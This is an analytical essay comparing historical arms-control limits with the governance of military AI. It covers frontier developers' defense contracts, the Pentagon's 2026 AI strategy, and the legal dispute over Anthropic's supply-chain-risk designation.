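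Scharre and Lamberth rated this ban a success in 2022. In 2024 the US government said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit against satellites. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space, but in April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

If the accusation is true, Russia has found a use for orbital nuclear weapons that mattered little in 1967. The United States and its allies now depend on thousands of small satellites, too many to shoot down one by one. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many of them at once. It would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, but Russia has fewer to lose.

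### What the comparative studies conclude

Scharre and Lamberth count a limit on a weapon as successful if it restrains what states do, whether or not anyone signed a treaty. They think success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how horrible or destabilizing governments find the weapon, weighed against its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether states can see that others are complying, and how many states must take part.

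This framework builds on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who each compared past attempts to regulate weapons. Both concluded that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on the outcome. Watts added that weapons are harder to restrict once armed forces have widely deployed them. Crootof found that public campaigns can help but are far from decisive.

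Several of Scharre and Lamberth's findings fit the cases well. Complete bans have lasted better than rules that permit a weapon for some purposes, especially in wartime. A 1980 agreement that regulated where armies could lay mines was, in their words, "a miserable failure", and its failure led to the total ban of 1997. Complicated treaties can work in peacetime if only two countries have to agree. Limits also build on earlier ones. For example, the 2008 ban on cluster munitions followed the model of the landmine ban.

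They also find that legal status has "little to no bearing" on success. That is roughly true of the great powers in wartime, but less so of the landmine convention, which delayed each of the five departing states by six months and is the reason Ukraine has to defend its suspension. As of 2022, no member of the cluster munitions convention had used the weapons. Law seems to restrain states that feel moderately safe and to delay those that don't.

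Of the 44 entries in their summary of the record, they rate 12 as failed, short-lived or collapsed, three as unknown, and 29 as at least partly successful. Some ratings are generous, such as calling the ban on biological weapons "generally successful" despite the Soviet program. Others quickly became outdated. They rate the row that includes New START "successful", and the two humanitarian bans have since lost members.

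Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay on cases of restraint includes technologies that governments or inventors delayed or dropped for reasons other than treaties. Maas writes that entrepreneurs in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Such a mistake is weak evidence of what a government would do under threat.

### The cases scored

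The scores below are judgments, based where possible on what officials thought before it was clear whether the limit would last. "Retaliation" means the fear that an enemy would respond in kind and do more harm than the weapon was worth.

| Limit | Military utility | Monitoring | Substitutes | Retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1899 declaration | Unknown, hoped to be high | Easy | None for breaking a deadlock | Weak | Broke within nine months of war |
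| Bombing of cities, 1939–40 | Believed high | Easy, but intent unclear | Few | Strong for Britain and Germany | Broke within a year |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High | Easy | Few for Germany | Weak | Broke in months, then in weeks |
| Interwar naval limits | High | Easy | Some | Medium | Lasted 14 years |
| Nuclear testing, 1958–61 | High | Easy in the air, disputed underground | Few | Weak by 1961 | Broke in under three years |
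| ABM Treaty | Disputed in 1972, higher by 2001 | Easy | Deterrence by missiles | Strong, then weak | Lasted 30 years |
| INF Treaty | Medium | Good with inspectors | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Medium | Lasted over 30 years |
| New START | High | Good until disrupted | Not needed, since it capped numbers | Medium | Expired after 15 years |
| Landmines, states near Russia | Low, then high | Moderate | Partial | None, since Russia was outside | Five states left |
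| Cluster munitions, Lithuania | High after 2022 | Moderate | Partial | None, since Russia was outside | First exit |
| Gas, Second World War | Medium | Easy | Explosives | Strong | Held between powers that had gas |
| Biological weapons, United States | Low | Very poor | Nuclear weapons | Weak | Held |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Apparently high | Very poor | Nuclear weapons | Weak | Secretly violated |
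| Blinding lasers | Low to medium | Easy once used | Many | Medium | Held, but hardly tested |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Low, perhaps rising | Poor | Missiles on land and at sea | Medium | Held, now in doubt |

Ease of monitoring is a poor predictor of which limits survived. Most of the limits that broke were easy to monitor, while the American renunciation of biological weapons lasted even though the United States could observe almost nothing of the Soviet program. This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which mainly explains which agreements rivals can reach. Few governments sign a treaty they cannot monitor, so most treaties that later collapse were fairly easy to monitor.

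In every case where a limit held, governments had another weapon that did much the same job. Having a substitute seems to help a limit survive, but it doesn't seem to be enough, since substitutes also existed when the INF Treaty collapsed and when the Soviet Union built biological weapons.

The scores also changed over time, and the treaties on missile defense and landmines lasted until a new threat gave each weapon a new use. Missile defense seemed more useful to Americans once they worried about a few North Korean missiles instead of thousands of Soviet ones. Russia was also much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so it could do less to punish an American exit. Landmines seemed obsolete in much of Europe in the 1990s but useful again once Russian infantry was attacking on a long front in Ukraine.

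### Are useful weapons ever given up?

Sceptics often argue that governments never give up a useful weapon, and nuclear weapons support this view. The states that rely on them have kept them, even though they are far more horrible than chemical weapons. By contrast, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles by 2022.

But the rule has too many exceptions to hold as stated. Chemical weapons had some battlefield value, but the major powers gave them up. Armies have mostly avoided expanding bullets since another Hague declaration of 1899 banned them, although police forces prefer them because they stop an attacker more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of modern missiles under the INF Treaty. More than 160 states joined the landmine ban, including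 some with long borders to defend.

A narrower version of the rule fits these cases better. Governments rarely give up a weapon that meets an urgent need nothing else can meet. An army can manage with ordinary bullets, and the superpowers had other missiles. But Germany in 1915 had no other obvious way to cut off Britain's supplies, and no other weapon could have replaced the atomic bomb.

A government's urgent needs depend on its enemies. In 1523 Henry VIII of England restricted guns to people with incomes of at least £100 a year, but when he went to war with France 20 years later, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have them. In Japan the Tokugawa rulers let firearms dwindle for some 250 years, according to a history by Noel Perrin that Scharre and Lamberth rely on. Japan had weak neighbors and almost no internal revolts. Its restraint ended soon after an American fleet arrived in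 1853 with guns that outclassed Japan's coastal defenses.

The landmine exits show the same thing within a single treaty. Finland joined in 2012 and gave up a weapon its army valued, destroying about a million mines. It withdrew when it judged that the danger from Russia had grown. Norway, which has a much shorter border with Russia, stayed. The narrower rule can still become circular, because the clearest evidence that a government urgently needed a weapon is often that it broke a limit to get it.

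### How far a small set of cases can be trusted

Fifteen rows are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, and the rows are not independent. Five involve Washington and Moscow bargaining over nuclear arms or missile defenses, and three of the recent endings followed from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Without that invasion, the landmine ban might now look like proof that humanitarian norms can outlast military interest.

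These cases are also famous, which biases the set toward weapons that caused trouble. Maas has listed about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many still need much more research. Adding them might make restraint look more common, unless most turn out to be ordinary cancellations.

Another weakness is that a limit can last a long time without ever facing a threat. Of the limits in the table that held, only the non-use of gas in the Second World War and the American renunciation of biological weapons clearly faced a serious test. Both survived for reasons that had little to do with trust.

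### What the cases suggest about military AI

Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military uses of AI would fail because it would lack a clear line. They compare it to a hypothetical pledge in the late nineteenth century not to use industrial technology in war, which would have left unclear whether troops could travel by train. Governments did restrict particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, so Scharre and Lamberth think limits on particular uses of AI are more realistic.

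A state could change a weapon's software as soon as inspectors left, so one answer is to regulate something visible. Governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties similarly banned certain missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

The wording of a ban on a new technology also matters. An 1868 declaration against exploding bullets set a weight limit of 400 grams. Modern ammunition has made that limit obsolete, but armies still respect the declaration's purpose and generally avoid bullets meant to explode inside the body. The gas declaration covered only projectiles, and Germany released gas from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend basing bans on what a weapon is intended to do, as the laser ban does, and leaving out technical details that may change.

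In an article comparing military AI with nuclear weapons, Maas is more hopeful about institutions. He argues that established norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organized groups of experts can prompt governments to start negotiating. He is less hopeful about safety, because complex systems can produce "normal accidents", in which small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. He therefore considers a promise of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate for many military uses of AI.

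His essay for Verfassungsblog lists features that made it easier for a state to abandon a technology alone: long, uncertain development with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He finds these absent or weaker in AI. Companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, and because several companies compete, no single official can cancel the work as a defense secretary might cancel a bomber.

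Scharre and Lamberth point out that a ban is easier before armed forces depend on a weapon and before it has advocates inside the government. But at that stage nobody knows how useful the weapon will be, and commanders who expect AI to transform war will be reluctant to give it up untried, much as Germany was with gas. Once armed forces have built a use of AI into their operations, limiting it could be very difficult, even if governments come to regret adopting it.

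## How frontier AI developers became part of US defense after 2024

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, prohibited military use of its models. By September 2026, eight technology companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and more than half of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used commercial AI models at work. Scharre and Lamberth think limits are easiest to set early. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them), that early period was short in the United States.

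### Developers drop their rules against military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) reported that the company had quietly deleted the military ban. OpenAI still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people with its products. *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools* (Robson, 2024) quoted a spokesperson as saying that some national security work fit the company's mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* (Palazzolo) pointed out that the narrower rule could also open a lucrative market. When a company drops such a rule, outsiders may have to compare versions of a web page to find out.

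On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. He told agencies to bring the leading commercial models into military and intelligence work faster and to protect the developers from foreign spies. He also told the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, to test new models for dangerous abilities before release if their developers agreed. An accompanying framework barred some uses, such as removing human control over actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

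Three developers announced defense work in November and December 2024. On 4 November Meta, whose license had prohibited military use of its Llama models, opened them to US national security agencies and their contractors. Reuters had reported three days earlier that Chinese military researchers had adapted an older Llama model, which anyone could download. On 7 November Anthropic said that the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud division would provide its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies. On 4 December OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve Anduril's anti-drone systems.

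On 4 February 2025, Google published a new version of its AI principles that dropped its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It had made those pledges in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to search drone video. Google also let the Maven contract lapse. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

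Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar case in an October 2024 essay, arguing that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI, then use it to deter rivals and offer them a share of the benefits. The companies may well sincerely fear that an authoritarian rival will get ahead, but that fear also supported a new line of business, and it is impossible to tell from their statements which motive mattered more.

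### The contracts of 2025 and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's first large contracts with the developers came in mid-2025. OpenAI received its award in June, according to Breaking Defense (2025). On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each of the four contracts was worth up to $200 million. The companies might receive less because they would have to compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

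Most of the paperwork was not public until The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

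Most Pentagon employees know the models from GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. It is mainly meant to reduce tedious office work. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon had 80,000 AI users that December and that 1.5 million people were on GenAI.mil by June. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives a total of 1.7 million by September, about 500,000 of whom used it almost every day.

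These figures are imprecise. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly user count higher than the total an official had given two days earlier. The counts of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, differ even more. The Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, claimed in its press release of 1 May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Two weeks later, CDAO head Cameron Stanley told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the number was over 60,000.

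### The January 2026 strategy

Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy (2026) on 9 January. It is a six-page memorandum, one of three he issued together, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth directed the armed forces to become "AI-first", meaning that they should redesign their work as though current AI had existed when they first planned it.

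Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" were to lead the way. One would develop agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another would turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil was a third. Most of Hegseth's other orders concerned speed:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Newest commercial models | In military use within 30 days of public release; a primary criterion for future purchases |
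| Seven leading projects | First demonstration within six months, with monthly progress reports |
| Requests for data from the CDAO | Any office that refuses must justify itself within seven days |
| Internal rules that slow fielding | A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any that are not set by statute |
| AI contracts | Must permit "any lawful use" within 180 days |
| Military exercises | Those without meaningful use of AI face a funding review |

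Hegseth wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", and elsewhere referred to "the AI arms race". He told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, and he may have meant agreement among offices. In AI research, the word means getting a model to act as its makers intend. If he meant it in that sense, he told the whole department to treat a central problem of AI safety as less dangerous than delay.

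The advocates of the hydrogen bomb at least argued from estimates of what the Soviets could do. Hegseth gave no such estimate in the memorandum and did not name a rival, although he wrote that the United States was ahead and attached a classified annex. Like the British officers who planned for a railway race in 1903, he did not consider the case in which neither side races. In the earlier model, this amounts to assuming there is zero probability that the rival will show restraint, which makes racing always the better choice, however much both sides would gain from stopping.

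Defense departments rarely propose arms control. The race Hegseth described is also about putting AI to military use, which is different from the race to train more capable models. Armed forces could adopt AI quickly for years using existing models. But the 30-day rule connects the two races because it rewards companies that keep releasing better models.

### Who supplies the classified networks

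Until early 2026, the Pentagon relied solely on Anthropic's models for its classified work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, calling this a mistake regardless of the department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He argued that a single supplier might fall behind the frontier and leave troops with a worse model.

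The Pentagon reached its first classified agreements with xAI and OpenAI in February, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). On 1 May it announced agreements with seven companies, and it added an eighth, Oracle, within hours (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). These eight agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for secret information, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive material.

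| Company | GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, since December 2025 | Agreement of May 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, since 31 August 2026 | Agreements of February and May 2026; in use on Maven |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Grok, since 31 August 2026 | Agreements of February and May 2026; in use on Maven |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, NVIDIA | None | Agreements of May 2026 |
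| Reflection | None | Agreement of May 2026, though it had released no model by July |
| Anthropic | None | About 90 percent replaced by 10 September 2026 |

The department describes the tasks only in general terms, such as combining data and helping commanders make decisions. The clearest example is the Maven Smart System, battle-management software from Palantir that grew out of the project Google left in 2018. Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran that began in February. He said in one passage that they had cut targeting times from days to seconds and in another that they had cut the time to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. He did not say how much of this came from the new language models and how much from older image-recognition software.

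Congress knows little about the terms of the agreements. Warren complained in July that the department had disclosed almost nothing except that they allow all lawful operational use. She asked whether it had offered other companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in a contract update that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement within hours. The clause is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but not that OpenAI agreed to provide one.

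### Would integration make a slowdown harder?

The armed forces now use frontier models in combat, so an order to switch them off would meet strong resistance. Elise Annett and James Giordano, in a commentary for the National Defense University, argue that putting commercial models on military networks changes who holds authority over decisions. But the Pentagon has shown it does not depend on any one developer. It replaced Anthropic's models in most classified work in a little over six months, and Michael said Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

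A company that slowed down alone would therefore be replaced by a competitor without slowing the military. If all developers paused training together, the armed forces could keep using the models they already had. The military's operational dependence on these models is a serious obstacle mainly to the bluntest agreements, which would shut down data centers because inspectors cannot tell what is running in them.

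Revenue only partly explains why frontier AI developers took on defense work. The four contracts of 2025 could pay out at most $800 million in total. By Stanley's figures, frontier AI companies raised more than $120 billion from investors that year, more than 150 times as much. OpenAI's contract was worth up to $100 million a year for two years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that he expected annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of the year, so the contract would add about 0.5 percent. The department has not published the value of the later classified agreements, which may be larger. Still, Anthropic was willing to lose its classified work over contract terms. A Cold War bomber manufacturer with one main customer would have found that much harder.

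A company that hopes to sell to the whole government has reason not to anger it, even if current sales are small. Fortune (2025) reported that when xAI won its Pentagon award, it also joined a purchasing list open to every federal agency. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

Staff with security clearances are another possible source of resistance to a slowdown. They work closely with officers and may come to share their view of the threat. Secrecy rules also prevent them from discussing what they know with most colleagues. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom Biddle interviewed, said the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. In June 2025 the Army Reserve made senior executives of OpenAI and Meta lieutenant colonels. Lopez notes in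 *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Stanley and much of his team came from the private sector. But evidence is lacking that these ties have led anyone to oppose a slowdown.

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Far more money has gone into elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules and started in 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. At the time, both companies held Pentagon contracts with the same maximum value, so defense work does not explain why the money went to opposite sides. Defense work also did not stop leading developers from calling for a slowdown later that year.

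The best-supported explanation is that the Pentagon itself wanted the newest models. According to Graham, its top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in September by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The Pentagon was defending its interest in a technology, much as the Air Force and the weapons laboratories did in the Cold War. Taken literally, the officer's objection does not apply to a slowdown that China joins.

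The department has not always obtained new models quickly. *'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (Lopez, 2026) records Hegseth's announcement in January that Grok would join GenAI.mil that month, but it arrived seven months late. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to join in early July, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that this took months of security testing. Stanley also said in September that the department lacked computing capacity and should choose models of the right size for each task. Given these problems, the department could probably live with slower releases for a while. The 30-day clock starts only when a company publishes a model, so even strict compliance would not require anyone to build the next one.

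The Pentagon's plans for its own computing could become a bigger obstacle to a slowdown. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon intends to build national computing centers of at least 100 megawatts, where it could train the largest models on classified data. A slowdown that covered only companies would let the Pentagon continue this work, while including the centers would require inspections of secret military sites, the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. In May the department was still preparing to build the centers, so the government could more easily agree to limits on them now than after they open.

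### Could closer ties help restraint?

Officials who test and use AI models can see failures for themselves, without relying on company claims or public alarm. This knowledge can matter when the president listens to the person who has it, as Eisenhower did with Killian in 1958. Biden's memorandum was meant to give the government some of this knowledge through testing before release. OpenAI made a related argument for its classified agreement in February 2026, saying that cleared safety researchers would stay involved in the work. In August, Tucker reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, though lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

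Hegseth told the CDAO to track how quickly it deployed AI, how many people used it and how much it affected missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and effect. What officials learn depends partly on these measures, which will capture benefits more readily than rare but serious failures. Studying biological weapons closely helped restraint in 1969 because officials concluded that the weapons added little, but officials who study AI closely may find it very useful. One official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, and wanted the department to catch up.

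Secrecy limits who can act on a warning, as it did in the hydrogen bomb decision. In her letter, Warren asked how the department checks the accuracy of targeting information from AI and whether it compares different companies' models before choosing one for a task.

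## Limits on AI set by developers and by the US government: the disputes of 2026

Anthropic lost its classified work for the Pentagon because it refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. One federal court set that decision aside, and another upheld it under a different law.

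### The two excluded uses

Judge Rita Lin described the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military users had always excluded the two uses, though they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon knew this when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in fall 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but continued to exclude the two uses.

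Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could be grave. The company also said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If so, a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it appeared to. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

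On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that invoking the act would have implied the company was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

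Anthropic rejected the lawful-use term on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal at about the same time. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". The eight companies now cleared for the classified networks accepted the term that Anthropic had rejected. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic.

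### What the designation does

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It rested on two laws that differ in whom they cover and which court reviews them:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| **Court** | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
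| **Ruling** | Set aside, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

The designation shuts Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts for the systems it covers. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in April that the designation also stops contractors from using Claude on defense contracts. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers. Hegseth had claimed the power to stop that too in his announcement of 27 February, but Lin ruled that he did not have it.

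The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behavior during an operation. He also objected that the company was "increasingly hostile" in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked that episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

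On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in both courts on 9 March. In California, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had misapplied a law meant for saboteurs. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

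The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology" during a war. At the May hearing, however, one of them, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

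Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the breadth of section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had already stopped the model from doing some tasks for government users.

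Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would shape through training. This is the majority's best point, because Lin's finding that delivered models do not change does not apply to future versions. But the Pentagon can test those versions too, and any developer could build hidden restrictions into its models.

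The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" limited section 4713 to deliberate, deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

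On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. The section 4713 designation stands until the court acts. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

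### Removal orders and exceptions

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. In mid-July the Air Force sent many of the largest military contractors a letter telling them to clear Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by the same deadline or risk their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors learned that they could disregard the instruction for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), apparently a New York Times article that other outlets reprinted, reported both the letter and the reversal.

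The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout. Anthropic had announced the model in April and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior NSA officials argued that without it, it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. They were also testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament", the phrase the Pentagon's top AI officer later used against calls for a slowdown.

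The designation may have been sincere despite the NSA's exception, since a government can reasonably ban a product from weapons while a few specialists use it under supervision. But section 4713 requires the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude, though the exception suggests that the Pentagon could distinguish between uses when it valued the model enough.

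### Who should decide on military use

The government argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters. A company that disagrees with the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons can ask Congress to change it. Soldiers also need to know that their software will do what they ask. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Even if the company always agreed, commanders could not count on its agreement when planning. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

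Anthropic's case is that a legal use can still be unsafe, and that the company that trained and tested a model may understand its failures better than the customer does. Anthropic also did not claim a right to keep the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

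Both sides therefore accept that the company may refuse and that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. They disagree about whether the Pentagon may also bar the company from other firms' defense work. The argument from democratic control supports choosing a different supplier but gives much weaker support to any penalty beyond that. The argument was stronger in early 2026, when no other company's models were in use on the classified networks and the United States was at war with Iran, and it weakened as competitors arrived.

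### What one company's refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its two limits but did not stop the Pentagon from obtaining other models on the terms it wanted. A limit set by one supplier mainly changes which company the customer uses, unless the customer has no good substitute. The NSA apparently had no good substitute for Mythos, and it kept the model despite the ban. A developer's influence on the government may therefore depend on how far ahead its models are. A company that slowed its development alone would gradually lose that advantage.

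The dispute provides much less evidence about a slowdown by all developers. It concerned the use of existing models, and Anthropic was not holding back its research; it announced Mythos five weeks after the designation. If every company slowed together, the Pentagon could not punish one by turning to another.

The appeals ruling would also be hard to use against a slowdown. It concerns a supplier that restricts a product the government wants to use, and a company that delayed its next model would not obviously fit that description. The Defense Production Act could be the greater threat, but Hegseth raised it only as a way to get the existing Claude without restrictions. The ruling might still affect limits on AI indirectly. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, and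 fewer public warnings from companies that know the models well would make it harder to build support for any limit.

### Export controls and private safety reviews

While it was fighting Anthropic's limits, the government imposed some of its own. For a short time in 2026 it placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, another advanced Anthropic model. The controls shut foreigners out of Mythos, including some who had helped create it. The government had lifted them by mid-July, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). That condition suggests that officials were worried about misuse, with good reason, because Mythos was skilled at breaking into computer systems.

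The episode shows that an administration hostile to regulation could restrict a frontier model quickly when it saw a security danger. But the controls only limited who could use the models and did not bar Anthropic from training better ones. They might have slowed the company's research if they had lasted, because some of its researchers had lost access.

In early August the administration called in executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers. It told them the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, break into classified American systems or attack the networks that control nuclear weapons. The reviews addressed dangers to the United States from someone else's use of AI, whereas Anthropic's two limits restricted what the US government itself could do. The Pentagon rejected those limits. Security officials seem most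 willing to accept restraint when it denies a capability to an enemy.

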